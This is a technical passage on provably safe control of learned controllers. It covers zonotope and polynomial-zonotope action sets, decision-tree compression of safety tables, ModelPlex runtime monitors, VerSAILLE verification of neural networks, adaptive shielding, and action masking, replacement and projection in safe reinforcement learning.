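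For a linear system, a polytope of actions is easy to check against a region of states if linear inequalities describe the invariant set. Each inequality requires g·x⁺ ≤ k, where x⁺ = Ax + Bu + Fd is the next state. The largest possible value of g·x⁺ is the sum of the largest g·Ax over the region, the largest g·Bu over the action polytope and the largest g·Fd over the disturbances. Finding each of these is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. Every action in the polytope keeps every state of the region in the set if and only if the sum is at most k for every inequality.

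Checking containment becomes hard if the invariant set is given as a list of corners. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (2026) notes that testing whether a polytope given by inequalities lies inside one given by corners is NP-hard. Converting between the two descriptions doesn't avoid the problem in high dimensions, because one can be vastly longer than the other, as with the 30-dimensional cube.

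### Zonotopes

A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors called generators. It contains every point that one can reach from the centre by adding each generator multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. If the generators are the columns of a matrix G, the zonotope is

{ c + Gb : every entry of b lies between −1 and 1 }.

Suppose a drone has two rotors with thrusts between 0 and 1, and tips over if the thrusts differ by more than 0.1. The admissible pairs form a narrow strip along the diagonal of a square. A zonotope with centre (0.5, 0.5) and generators (0.45, 0.45), (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05) describes this strip exactly. Each corner is found by starting at the centre and adding or subtracting each generator. Adding all three gives (1, 1), for example, and subtracting the third instead gives (1, 0.9). The other four corners are (0.9, 1), (0, 0.1), (0, 0) and (0.1, 0). The strip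 has an area of 0.19, but the largest box inside it with sides along the axes has an area of only 0.01, so using a separate interval for each rotor would exclude about 95% of the admissible pairs.

Stolz and colleagues ran into this problem with a simulated two-rotor drone, whose rotation depends on the difference between the thrusts and whose vertical motion depends on their sum. When they restricted the shape to an interval for each thrust, their optimiser often found no solution. Zonotopes worked, and covered on average 28% of the available actions for this drone, 25% for a drone with four action variables and 70% for the point avoiding an obstacle.

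An action u lies in a zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G if some multipliers b between −1 and 1 satisfy Gb = u − c. This can be tested by minimising the largest absolute value among the multipliers that satisfy the equation and checking that the result is at most 1. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024) note in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* that this problem is convex and can be solved efficiently. Finding the nearest permitted action is a quadratic program over the multipliers. Sampling a permitted action is especially simple, because any random multipliers between −1 and 1 give one. However, when there are more generators than action variables, these samples cluster towards the centre, and sampling evenly requires a method such as hit-and-run.

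Stolz and colleagues measured how long training took with three ways of using a zonotope.

| Hours per training run | Point and obstacle | Two-rotor drone | Drone with 4 action variables | Walking robot, 6 action variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No zonotope | 0.045 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Agent picks the multipliers | 0.70 | 2.53 | 1.53 | 0.56 |
| Program finds boundary points | 0.87 | 3.14 | 2.03 | 0.96 |
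| Hit-and-run sampling | 1.62 | 4.08 | 3.13 | about 60 |

In the first three tasks, most of the extra time goes into computing a new zonotope for each state. The walking robot uses one fixed zonotope, so its column shows only the time needed to use the shape. Hit-and-run is slow there because it is set to take 216 jumps for each action, the cube of the number of action variables.

The walking robot's power limit restricts the length of the action vector to at most 1. The permitted actions form a six-dimensional ball, which fills about 8% of the box of available actions. The largest box inside the ball would cover only 6% of the ball. Stolz and colleagues instead approximated the ball from inside with a zonotope of 36 generators.

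A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so it fits a lopsided set badly. For example, the largest zonotope inside a triangle covers two thirds of its area. A constrained zonotope adds linear conditions on the multipliers, so it need not be symmetric. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* that constrained zonotopes can represent any convex polytope.

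### Proving that the next states stay inside

Stolz and colleagues build the largest zonotope of actions that they can prove will keep the next state in an invariant set. The user fixes the directions of the generators, and an optimiser chooses the zonotope's centre and the length of each generator. Computing a zonotope's exact volume is slow, so the optimiser maximises the geometric mean of the generator lengths instead.

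In the proof, the region of states, the disturbances and the invariant set are zonotopes too. For a linear model x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, the possible next states then also form a zonotope. Its centre is A times the centre of the region, plus B times the centre of the action set, plus the centre of the disturbances. Its generators are those of the region multiplied by A, those of the action set multiplied by B, and those of the disturbances. Stolz and colleagues include in w both the linearisation error and the curvature of the motion between steps, so the proof also covers the time between decisions.

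The remaining question is whether this zonotope, with centre c₁ and generators G₁, lies inside the invariant set, with centre c₂ and generators G₂. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, give a sufficient test. It looks for a matrix Γ and a vector β such that

G₁ = G₂Γ and c₂ − c₁ = G₂β,

and such that, in every row, the absolute values of the entries of Γ and β add up to at most 1. Any next state c₁ + G₁b then equals c₂ + G₂(Γb − β). Every entry of Γb − β lies between −1 and 1, so the state belongs to the invariant set. The conditions remain linear when the centre and lengths of the action zonotope are unknown too, which lets the optimiser search for everything at once.

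Take the earlier system x⁺ = 1.5x + u with the invariant set |x| ≤ 0.5 and states from 0 to 0.25. The region has centre 0.125 and generator 0.125. If the actions have centre m and generator g, the next states have centre 0.1875 + m and generators 0.1875 and g. The invariant set has centre 0 and generator 0.5, so the test requires

0.1875 + g + |0.1875 + m| ≤ 0.5.

The largest g is 0.3125, with m = −0.1875. This gives the actions from −0.5 to 0.125, the same range that Ye and colleagues' method produces for this cell.

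In higher dimensions the test can reject a zonotope that does lie inside. Sadraddini and Tedrake compared it with an exact check of all corners on more than 10,000 random zonotopes in 3 to 10 dimensions. For nearly 98% of them, the largest scale the test accepted was within 1% of the true maximum, and the gap never exceeded 10%. Shrinking a ten-dimensional shape by 10% in every direction leaves only 35% of its volume. They expected larger losses above ten dimensions but could not check, because the number of corners grows too fast. Deciding containment exactly is co-NP-hard, as is checking a polytope's invariance from its inequalities. Kulmburg and colleagues later proved a bound that explains why the linear test is so accurate.

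### Polynomial zonotopes

The obstacle problem also arises when the action acts on the motion nonlinearly. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, use an example with ẋ₁ = 4 + 2x₂u₁, plus a small disturbance, and ẋ₂ = 1.7 + u₁u₂. The system starts at (0, 0) and holds one action for a second. The obstacle consists of all points with 4x₁ + x₂ ≥ 14 and x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 8. Without the disturbance, three actions lead to these positions:

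| Action (u₁, u₂) | Position after one second | 4x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + 4x₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.625, 0) | (2.94, 1.70) | 13.45 | 9.74 | Misses |
| (−0.35, 2) | (3.65, 1.00) | 15.60 | 7.65 | Misses |
| (−0.4875, 1), their average | (3.41, 1.21) | 14.85 | 8.26 | Hits |

No convex shape can contain the first two actions without the third.

A polynomial zonotope also allows products of multipliers, such as b₁b₂ or b₁², so its outline can be curved and non-convex. Kochdumper and colleagues describe the possible positions with the same multipliers as the action, then substitute these positions into the inequalities for the obstacle. Each side of the obstacle gives a polynomial condition on the multipliers, and an action is safe if it satisfies at least one. Disturbances, measurement errors and approximation errors get separate multipliers. The method moves the sides of the obstacle outwards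 far enough to cover all values of these multipliers, so the conditions hold for every state within the measurement error.

Testing whether an action is safe requires evaluating a few polynomials. Finding the nearest safe action requires solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Here these variables select which side of the obstacle to pass. Kochdumper and colleagues warn that random sampling, which draws actions and discards the unsafe ones, often fails when there are many action variables.

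Solving for the nearest action took 0.004 seconds on average for a drone whose safe actions formed a convex set, so no side had to be chosen. In simulated traffic it took 0.043 seconds, or 0.035 after merging similar conditions. On the on-board computer of a small racing car it took 0.14 seconds. The last two used simpler forms of the problem, made by enclosing some or all of the curved terms in ordinary zonotopes. This overestimates the possible positions and so rules out some safe actions. Another simplification keeps only the largest convex part of the safe actions, which again rules out passing the obstacle on one side.

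The basic method guarantees safety only over its planning horizon, which ranged from 0.5 to 3 seconds in the experiments. Its safe actions are therefore admissible only if something else ensures safety afterwards, such as a requirement that every plan end in a safe stop.

### Tables compressed into decision trees

The tables that grid methods produce can be tested, searched and sampled like any finite list, and a sound grid computation covers every state in a cell. Storing millions of cells on a small device is difficult. Uppaal Coshy shrinks its table by grouping cells that permit the same actions into larger rectangles.

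*dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) instead builds decision trees from the top down. The algorithm splits the states by a question such as "is the temperature in room 2 at most 20.6 degrees?", choosing the question that best separates cells with different lists of actions. It repeats this in each part until all the cells in a part have the same list. The tree then reproduces the table exactly, so the proof still holds. Finding the smallest such tree is NP-complete (*dtControl 2.0*, 2021).

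Ashok and colleagues also built trees that keep only one action per state, choosing at each split the action that most of the remaining states share.

| Controller | Cells in the table | Leaves, all actions kept | Leaves, one action kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
| Voltage converter | 593,089 | 136 | 5 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| Helicopter | 280,539 | 3,174 | 115 |
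| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 21,598 |
| Traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 98 |

A decision tree that keeps all safe actions needs more leaves because states with different lists of safe actions need separate leaves, and k actions can form up to 2ᵏ different lists. Better questions in the tree can offset part of this increase. For example, allowing a question to combine several temperatures shrinks the heating tree that keeps all actions from 8,649 leaves to 67.

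The smallest trees are easy to read. The four-leaf heating tree uses the temperatures of only two rooms, so the other eight need no sensors. The cruise-control tree showed that the car braked when the car in front was far away, which exposed a mistake in the model.

Keeping only one action per state preserves a pure safety guarantee but can break a guarantee of reaching a goal, as *dtControl 2.0* warns. If a tree kept only "wait" for the robot at the door, the robot would stay there forever. A tree with one action per state also leaves a learning agent nothing to choose from.

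## Checking and supervising a learned controller against an action set

The safety proof for an action set covers any controller that takes only admissible actions, even a neural network trained after the proof was made. A monitor can enforce this condition at run time by testing each action and replacing any that fails with a fallback. Alternatively, a verifier can prove before deployment that the network never picks an action outside the set.

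The safety proof carries over to handwritten controllers in the same way. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) starts from control envelopes for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars, and narrows each envelope to a controller with one action per state. The envelope's safety proof also applies to that controller.

### Monitors derived from a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) generates run-time monitors automatically from a verified model. Its main example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and m. The controller sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds. The envelope permits any flow with −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, because an inflow of (m − x)/ε can at most fill the tank by the next decision.

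Mitsch and Platzer's monitor takes the states before and after a step and checks whether some run of the verified model leads from one to the other. Checking only the current state can catch a problem too late. A monitor that checks whether a tank's level x is at most its limit m raises the alarm only after the tank has overflowed. Checking whether the state is still in the invariant set has a similar flaw, since the proof does not show how to recover a state that has already left.

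They write this condition as a formula in differential dynamic logic, a logic for proving properties of hybrid systems. The formula contains a loop and a differential equation, which makes it too slow to evaluate while the system runs. Before deployment, the theorem prover KeYmaera X replaces the loop with a single round, solves the equation and eliminates the quantifiers. For the tank, this leaves

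−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε,

where a plus sign marks a value after the step and t⁺ is the time that has passed. Every rewriting step yields a formula that implies the previous one. The monitor may therefore raise false alarms, but it never accepts a transition that the model rules out.

Three monitors use this method at different moments.

| Monitor | When it runs | What it checks |
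|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before an action reaches the actuators | The envelope permits the action |
| Model monitor | At the start of the next decision | The observed motion fits the model's equations |
| Prediction monitor | Before an action reaches the actuators | The system stays in the invariant set even if its motion departs from the model by a stated amount |

In a simulation with a decision every two seconds, the controller commanded too much inflow after four seconds. The controller monitor rejected the command and drained the tank instead. Later, an unmodelled inflow of 0.05 per second began. The controller's command was permissible, so only the model monitor could detect the problem, which it did two seconds later. The tank stayed safe because the disturbance was small.

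The monitors are short enough to run on modest hardware. Controller monitors contained 12 arithmetic and logical operators for the tank, 78 for a cruise control, 108 for a ground robot and 163 for a speed limiter. The faster of two synthesis methods generated each one in under 24 seconds. Mitsch and Platzer evaluate the formulas using intervals guaranteed to contain the true values, so that rounding errors cannot make a monitor accept an action it should reject.

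### Learning behind a monitor

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use these monitors to restrict a learning agent's actions, a method they call justified speculative control. If the last transition passed the model monitor, the agent may choose any action that passes the controller monitor. Otherwise, it may choose any available action.

The last rule is defensible because, once the observed motion contradicts the model, the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the permitted actions. Mitsch and Platzer instead switch to a fixed fallback, which is sensible for a train because full braking helps even when the rails are wetter than the model assumes. For a skidding car, the modelled fallback may be the wrong response, and a learner might find a better one. When the motion departs from the model, neither method guarantees anything unless the departure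 is bounded.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the model is accurate, the agent never reaches an unsafe state while learning. If there is also a known-safe fallback, the guarantee extends to the finished policy. They tested the method on a car following another car, using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that stores an estimated value for each action in each state. The table shows what the policies did from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps.

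| Environment | Learner | Crashes | Loses the car in front | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Supervised | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Unsupervised | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Distance jumps by −2 units with 5% probability | Supervised | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Distance jumps by −2 units with 5% probability | Unsupervised | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The safety result is clear, but the supervised policy lost the other car from 96% of the starting states. The envelope allows the follower to drop back at every decision, and the learner usually dropped back. A variant rewards the agent for returning to states that the model describes. When the jumps happened half the time, this variant reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34, too small a change to support a firm conclusion.

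### Checking a network once

A monitor has to run for as long as the controller does. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer present a method that moves the check to before deployment in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). The method, VerSAILLE, has four steps:

1. Take an envelope with a proved invariant, from CESAR, a theorem prover or the published literature.
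2. Derive its controller monitor with ModelPlex.
3. Form the query "is there a state in the invariant where the network's action fails the monitor?"
4. Give the query and the network to a neural network verifier.

If the verifier proves that no such state exists, then by the earlier induction the system is safe for unlimited time under the model. The verifier does not need to simulate the motion, because the envelope's proof already covers it.

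Suppose the earlier train, which decides once per second and brakes at up to 1 m/s², is travelling at 20 m/s. A small network sets its acceleration to (d − 220)/20, where d is the distance to e, and limits the result to between −1 and 0.5. The envelope permits coasting beyond 220 metres, but the query finds violations at every distance between 220 and about 230.4 metres. At 225 metres, for example, the network accelerates at 0.25 m/s². A second later the train has 204.88 metres left at 20.25 m/s and needs 205.03 metres to stop, so it will overshoot by about 16 centimetres even with full braking. Changing 220 to 221 in the rule removes every violation at this speed. A complete check also covers all other speeds.

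The query contains squares of the speed and complicated combinations of "and" and "or". Standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed arrangement. Teuber and colleagues therefore built an algorithm, Mosaic, that encloses each curved condition between linear pieces, divides the inputs into regions and passes each region to a standard verifier. Because a reported violation may result only from this approximation, an SMT solver checks it against the exact condition. The solver considers only the surrounding inputs on which the network is linear, so it never has to represent the whole network. Given enough time, Mosaic thus gives the right answer for every ReLU network. For one aircraft query, an approach that expands all combinations could face up to 39 trillion cases, while Mosaic generated 19,000.

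The networks in the aircraft study advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. They are based on ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's collision avoidance system. Each has 270 ReLU neurons and handles the cases that follow one piece of earlier advice. Teuber and colleagues checked eight of them against an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe, for intruders in level flight. They left out the advice "clear of conflict".

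| Previous advice | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 hours |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 hours |
| The six advisories to climb or descend at a minimum rate | All unsafe, with 5,259 to 49,428 violating regions each | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

In one violation, the network first advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then reverses to a descent, which leads to a near collision six seconds later that the pilot could have avoided. A partial search of cases with climbing or descending intruders also found violations in the two networks that had passed.

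Testing can miss unsafe actions. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind, and it flew 30,000 steps without a crash. Checking the network against the action set then revealed potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The dangerous sequences of gusts were so unlikely under the random wind used for testing that they never came up.

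The regions where a controller chooses unsafe actions can also guide its retraining. A cruise-control network with 256 neurons chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs. After two rounds of retraining, with about 13% of runs starting in those regions, violations remained only at distances below 0.08 units, where an emergency brake can take over.

### Against simulating the closed loop

Closed-loop verification starts from a set of initial states and, without using an envelope, computes step by step an overestimate of all the states that the network and the physics together can reach. The overestimate tends to grow with each step, and the guarantee covers only the computed steps. Teuber and colleagues compared this method with the envelope approach on the cruise-control task.

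| Tool | Share of the states examined | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 0.009% | 711 s | Safe for 0.1 seconds |
| JuliaReach, CORA, POLAR | 0.009% | | Unknown |
| VerSAILLE with Mosaic | 100% | 124 s | Safe for unlimited time |

The last row is for the retrained network, outside the tiny region that needs the emergency brake.

A closed-loop tool could also prove that no single step leaves the invariant, which would give the same guarantee for unlimited time. But NNV, one such tool, accepts only regions with flat sides, so Teuber and colleagues had to approximate the invariant's curved edge. With a coarse approximation, NNV wrongly verified part of the original network's inputs, despite known violations there. The approximation leaves out states near the edge, where violations are most likely.

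The comparison favours VerSAILLE in one respect, because the envelope it relies on has already been proved, while closed-loop tools need no such proof. Closed-loop tools also consider only the states that the network reaches, so they can accept a network that is safe even though it violates the envelope. An action that violates the most permissive envelope is dangerous, but one that violates only a stricter envelope may be safe.

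The "unlimited time" claim also depends on the ranges of values in the query. The cruise-control check covers distances up to 100 units and relative speeds between −200 and 200, so the proof does not apply to a run that leaves these ranges.

If a network is too large to verify, only the monitor can be used of the two options. A monitor works with any network but needs a fallback that is ready at every decision. A one-off check requires no intervention at run time but must be repeated whenever the network is retrained. Repeating it takes fairly little work, since the envelope's proof and the query stay the same.

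### Envelopes that widen as the agent learns

An envelope that must hold in all conditions has to be designed for the worst case. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves the safety of an envelope whose formulas contain symbolic bounds on unknown quantities. As measurements tighten these bounds at run time, the envelope permits more actions.

In one train model, a commanded acceleration u produces an actual acceleration θu + φ, with θ and φ unknown. The envelope uses the braking rate that the current bounds guarantee, which is the braking command B multiplied by the lower bound on θ, minus the upper bound on φ. With B = 1 m/s² and bounds of 0.8 and 0.1, this rate is 0.7 m/s², so a train at 20 m/s needs 286 metres to stop. If measurements tighten the bounds to 0.95 and 0.02, it needs only 215 metres. The user must prove that tighter bounds never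 shrink the invariant, so that new measurements cannot make a safe state unsafe.

Measurements contain noise, so each new bound holds only with some probability. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² and the user accepts a one-in-100-million chance that the bound is wrong, a single measurement needs a safety margin of 0.56 m/s², while the average of 25 measurements needs only 0.11 m/s². On a track with a changing slope, older measurements also become less relevant, so the shield adds a margin proportional to the distance travelled since each measurement. The agent can learn which measurements to combine and when.

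It must make that choice without seeing the measured values, because otherwise it could take many readings, keep the most favourable one and obtain a bound that is too optimistic. For the same reason, it cannot reuse a measurement in a later decision. Each update also uses up part of a fixed budget of failure probability. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving but still apply. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run is safe with probability at least one minus the initial budget. The budgets add up over many training episodes, so 4,000 episodes with a budget of 10⁻⁷ each have a total risk of at most 0.04%.

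They compared three agents on four tasks, training each three times. The fixed shield uses the same envelope without updating its bounds.

| Task | Return without shield | Return with fixed shield | Return with adaptive shield | Training crashes without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes and low noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
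| Train on varied tracks, regular slopes and high noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shielded agent crashed in any run, during or after training. The adaptive shield recovered more than half of the return lost under the fixed shield on the first track, and most or all of it on the other tasks. A fixed envelope can be useless. In the robot task, the robot has to cross a river by a bridge whose position it doesn't know, so the fixed shield never lets it cross. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

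This approach to shielding requires an expert to write the model and prove its properties. In the case studies, 27 of the 32 proofs were automatic or nearly so, and an experienced user could do each of the others in under an hour. Shielding took up less than 15% of the training time.

### When the real system departs from the model

The main objection to all these methods is that they prove safety only for a model of the system. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) acknowledges that a proof makes the real system safe only as far as the model describes it adequately. For example, a network that passes VerSAILLE's check may still crash a train whose brakes are more worn than the model assumes.

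The model monitor checks for this by comparing the observed motion with the equations. Suppose ice reduces the train's braking from 1 to 0.7 m/s², and the train starts to brake at 20 m/s with 205 metres left. After one second the model predicts 19 m/s, but the train is moving at 19.3 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor has correctly detected that the proof no longer applies, but the train now needs 266 metres to stop and has only 185 left, so no action can stop it in time.

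Detection therefore needs a margin, which requires a bound on how far reality can depart from the model. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible without such a bound. Their prediction monitor uses it to reject an action while there is still time. One can also build the bound into the envelope from the start. An envelope that assumed braking of at least 0.7 m/s² would have made the train start braking 286 metres from e, which is 86 metres earlier than necessary on a dry day. Adaptive shielding aims to reduce this unnecessary early braking.

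Feng and colleagues also assume that the user knows the size of the measurement noise and how quickly the slope can change. If the noise in the earlier example were twice as large as assumed, the average of 25 measurements would give a wrong bound about once in 400 times, instead of once in 100 million. These assumptions are at least numbers that an engineer can check. Feng and colleagues argue that methods based on Gaussian processes, a statistical way to learn unknown functions from data, make similar assumptions less explicitly, in a form that experiments can hardly test.

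A proof about the model may also fail to cover the software that runs the controller. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) use three theorem provers to carry the proof from the model down to the executable program. The proof still assumes that the physical environment behaves like the model, and verified monitors check this assumption at run time. The team tested the resulting controller on commodity robot hardware.

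### Errors in what the system perceives

Every monitor reads the state from sensors, and the proof assumes that these readings are correct or have bounded error. Fulton and Platzer assume that the agent observes the whole state directly. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) derives monitors for systems in which sensors reveal only part of the state. If the error has a known bound, the envelope can allow for it, as Kochdumper and colleagues do for measurement error.

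The model monitor cannot detect some errors. Suppose the train's position sensor always overstates the distance to e by 10 metres. At 20 m/s the sensor reads 231 metres, so the controller monitor permits full acceleration, although the true distance is 221 metres. One second later the sensor reads 210.75 metres, exactly as the model predicts, because a constant error cancels out in the difference between two readings. The train actually has 200.75 metres left and needs 210.1 metres to stop.

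Cameras and the networks that interpret their images can make errors that have no useful bound. If a car's vision system misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian does not appear in the state. The controller monitor then approves an action that would be safe on an empty road, and the model monitor detects no problem because the car moves as the equations predict.

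## Masking, replacing and projecting a learner's actions

When a monitor rejects a learning agent's action, another action has to go to the actuators, and the agent has to learn from the result of an action it did not choose. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways of keeping an agent's actions within a safe set. Action masking lets the agent choose only from the safe set. Action replacement lets it propose any available action and replaces an unsafe proposal with a safe action, such as a fallback or a random draw from the safe set. Action projection replaces an unsafe proposal with the closest safe action.

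Masking, replacing and projecting all give the same guarantee, because the induction proof does not depend on how the controller picks an admissible action. They differ in what the agent learns and how much reward it gets.

### One proposal, several outcomes

Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s, 215 metres from e. Its actuators allow accelerations from −1 to 0.5 m/s², of which those from −1 to about −0.25 are admissible, and the agent proposes 0.3. A linear mask squeezes the whole available range, 1.5 wide, onto the safe range, 0.75 wide:

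−1 + (0.3 + 1) × 0.75/1.5 = −0.35.

| Method | Proposal 0.3 becomes | Admissible one second later | Proposal −0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | about −0.25 | −1 to about −0.995 | −0.5 |
| Replacement by full braking | −1 | −1 to about −0.21 | −0.5 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | anything from −1 to −0.25 | depends on the draw | −0.5 |
| Linear mask | −0.35 | −1 to about −0.89 | −0.75 |

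Krasowski and colleagues encountered the problem in the third column in their experiments. The nearest safe action lies on the edge of the safe set, so after a projection the agent has hardly any choice left. In this example, the train must brake almost fully from then on. The last column shows that the linear mask has the drawback of also changing proposals that were already safe.

The choice of method also affects exploration. If an untrained agent proposes accelerations evenly across the available range, half of its proposals are unsafe. Under projection, half of all steps then use exactly −0.25, and under the braking fallback half use −1. Random replacement and the linear mask both spread the steps evenly over the safe range. But random replacement keeps choosing actions at random for as long as the agent makes unsafe proposals, even if the agent has already found a good action.

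### Shields before and after the agent

Bloem and colleagues had proposed attaching a shield to a system to enforce safety at run time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to learning agents. In its example, an agent operates the inlet valve of a hot water tank and has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

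The shield is the most permissive safe policy in a 602-state game between the controller and the tank. For example, it forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could take a tank at 94 litres to 100. The game needs only a coarse model of the water level and omits the heater, so the agent can learn about energy use without affecting the safety proof.

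A pre-emptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, which amounts to masking. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice afterwards and changes it only if it is unsafe. Fulton and Platzer's supervised agent is an example of masking, since it chooses among the actions that pass a monitor.

The tank's shield must record when the valve opened, because whether the valve may close depends on that time. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can observe the shield's state as well as the system's. Otherwise the safe actions at a given water level could change from one time to another for no reason the agent could observe. With the shield's state included, masked learning is ordinary learning in a system where only safe actions are available.

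A post-posed shield also works with a finished policy whose designers knew nothing of the shield. When the shield rejects a proposal during training, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest giving the agent either a punishment or the reward that the replacement action earned. With the replacement's reward, the agent has no reason to stop making unsafe proposals, because the shield turns them into safe actions. A punishment discourages unsafe proposals but does not guarantee that none remain in the final policy, so the shield has to stay in place either way.

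### Choosing among several safe actions

A post-posed shield usually has several safe actions to choose from. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit a ranked list, from which the shield executes the first safe action. If the agent ranks all its actions by predicted return, the shield executes the safe action with the highest predicted return. Masked Q-learning makes the same choice by maximizing estimated value over only the safe actions.

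Masking also changes how such an agent learns. After an action a in state s, with reward r and next state s′, Q-learning adjusts its estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. Krasowski and colleagues restrict this maximum to safe actions when they mask DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. Without the restriction, the estimate for a safe action could depend on the imagined value of an unsafe one that the agent never gets to try.

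If a policy assigns probabilities to a finite list of actions, a mask sets the probabilities of unsafe actions to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose the policy accelerates with probability 0.5, coasts with 0.3 and brakes with 0.2. At 20 m/s and 225 metres from e, full acceleration is unsafe, so the masked policy coasts with probability 0.6 and brakes with 0.4.

Ranking actions by predicted return is unreliable early in training, when the predictions are poor. Other replacement rules do not need these predictions. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Shao and colleagues that samples actions near the learner's proposed action and executes the closest safe one. They also cite Fisac and colleagues, who argue that in uncertain real environments, moving as far as possible from danger performs better than projection. Ceusters and colleagues found that a fallback earned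 more than random safe actions in energy management.

In the drone experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, which rule did better depended on the version of PPO, a common learning algorithm. When PPO chose from a continuous range of actions, the fallback had a higher average reward than random safe actions (−0.27 against −0.39). When it chose from a finite list, random safe actions did better (−0.13 against −0.34).

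### What the agent stores for learning

The agent learns from records of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the executed action differs from the proposed one, the record could contain either. In the train example, suppose projection changes a proposed action of 0.3 to −0.25, the step earns a reward of 4, and the penalty for an unsafe proposal is the squared distance between the two actions, 0.55² ≈ 0.30.

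| What the record contains | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal | 0.3 | 4 |
| The proposal, with a penalty | 0.3 | 3.70 |
| The executed action | −0.25 | 4 |
| Both, as two records | 0.3 and −0.25 | 3.70 and 4 |

The executed action is an accurate record of what happened, but some algorithms cannot use it properly. PPO is on-policy, meaning it assumes its current policy chose the recorded actions. Off-policy algorithms, such as DQN and TD3, can also learn from actions their current policy did not choose.

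This difference shows up in experiments by Krasowski and colleagues on a simulated drone. With random replacement and PPO choosing from a finite list of actions, storing the executed action gave an average reward of −0.42, and the trained policy needed correction in 82% of steps. Storing the proposed action with a penalty gave −0.11 and almost no corrections. With TD3, storing the executed action gave −0.18 with corrections in 7% of steps, and storing the proposed action with a penalty gave −0.21 with corrections in 13%.

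On average over all algorithms, penalising unsafe proposals gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections for both replacement and projection. Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty but warn that it could fail in other environments, because an agent may find unintended ways to avoid it. With masking there is no unsafe proposal to penalise. If the actions form a finite list, the proposed and executed actions are the same. A continuous mask, however, changes almost every action, and storing the changed action makes the learning inconsistent.

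### Many proposals, one action

Suppose the best acceleration for passenger comfort at 215 metres is −0.5, and the policy proposes 0.3. Projection turns every proposal from −0.25 to 0.5 into −0.25, so a slightly lower proposal gives the same action, and the agent gets no signal that braking harder would be better. With the linear mask, lowering the proposal by 0.1 lowers the action by 0.05, so the agent still gets a signal, but a weaker one.

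Markgraf and colleagues call this loss of information action aliasing. With several action variables, projection onto an edge of the safe set loses only the component of the proposal perpendicular to that edge. For the half-space 3u₁ + 4u₂ ≥ 2, for example, the proposals (0, 0) and (−0.3, −0.4) both become (0.24, 0.32), but proposals that differ along the edge give different actions. At a corner of the safe set, every proposal in a wedge becomes the same action, so differences in all directions are lost.

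How much this matters depends on where the projection sits. Many algorithms train a policy together with a critic, a network that predicts returns, and shift the policy's actions in the direction in which the critic's prediction rises. Markgraf and colleagues compare two designs:

- **Projection in the environment.** The policy outputs unsafe proposals, and the critic learns their value. An accurate critic gives all aliased proposals the same value, so its slope in the lost direction is zero. An inaccurate critic may still have a slope there, which can get the policy moving again.
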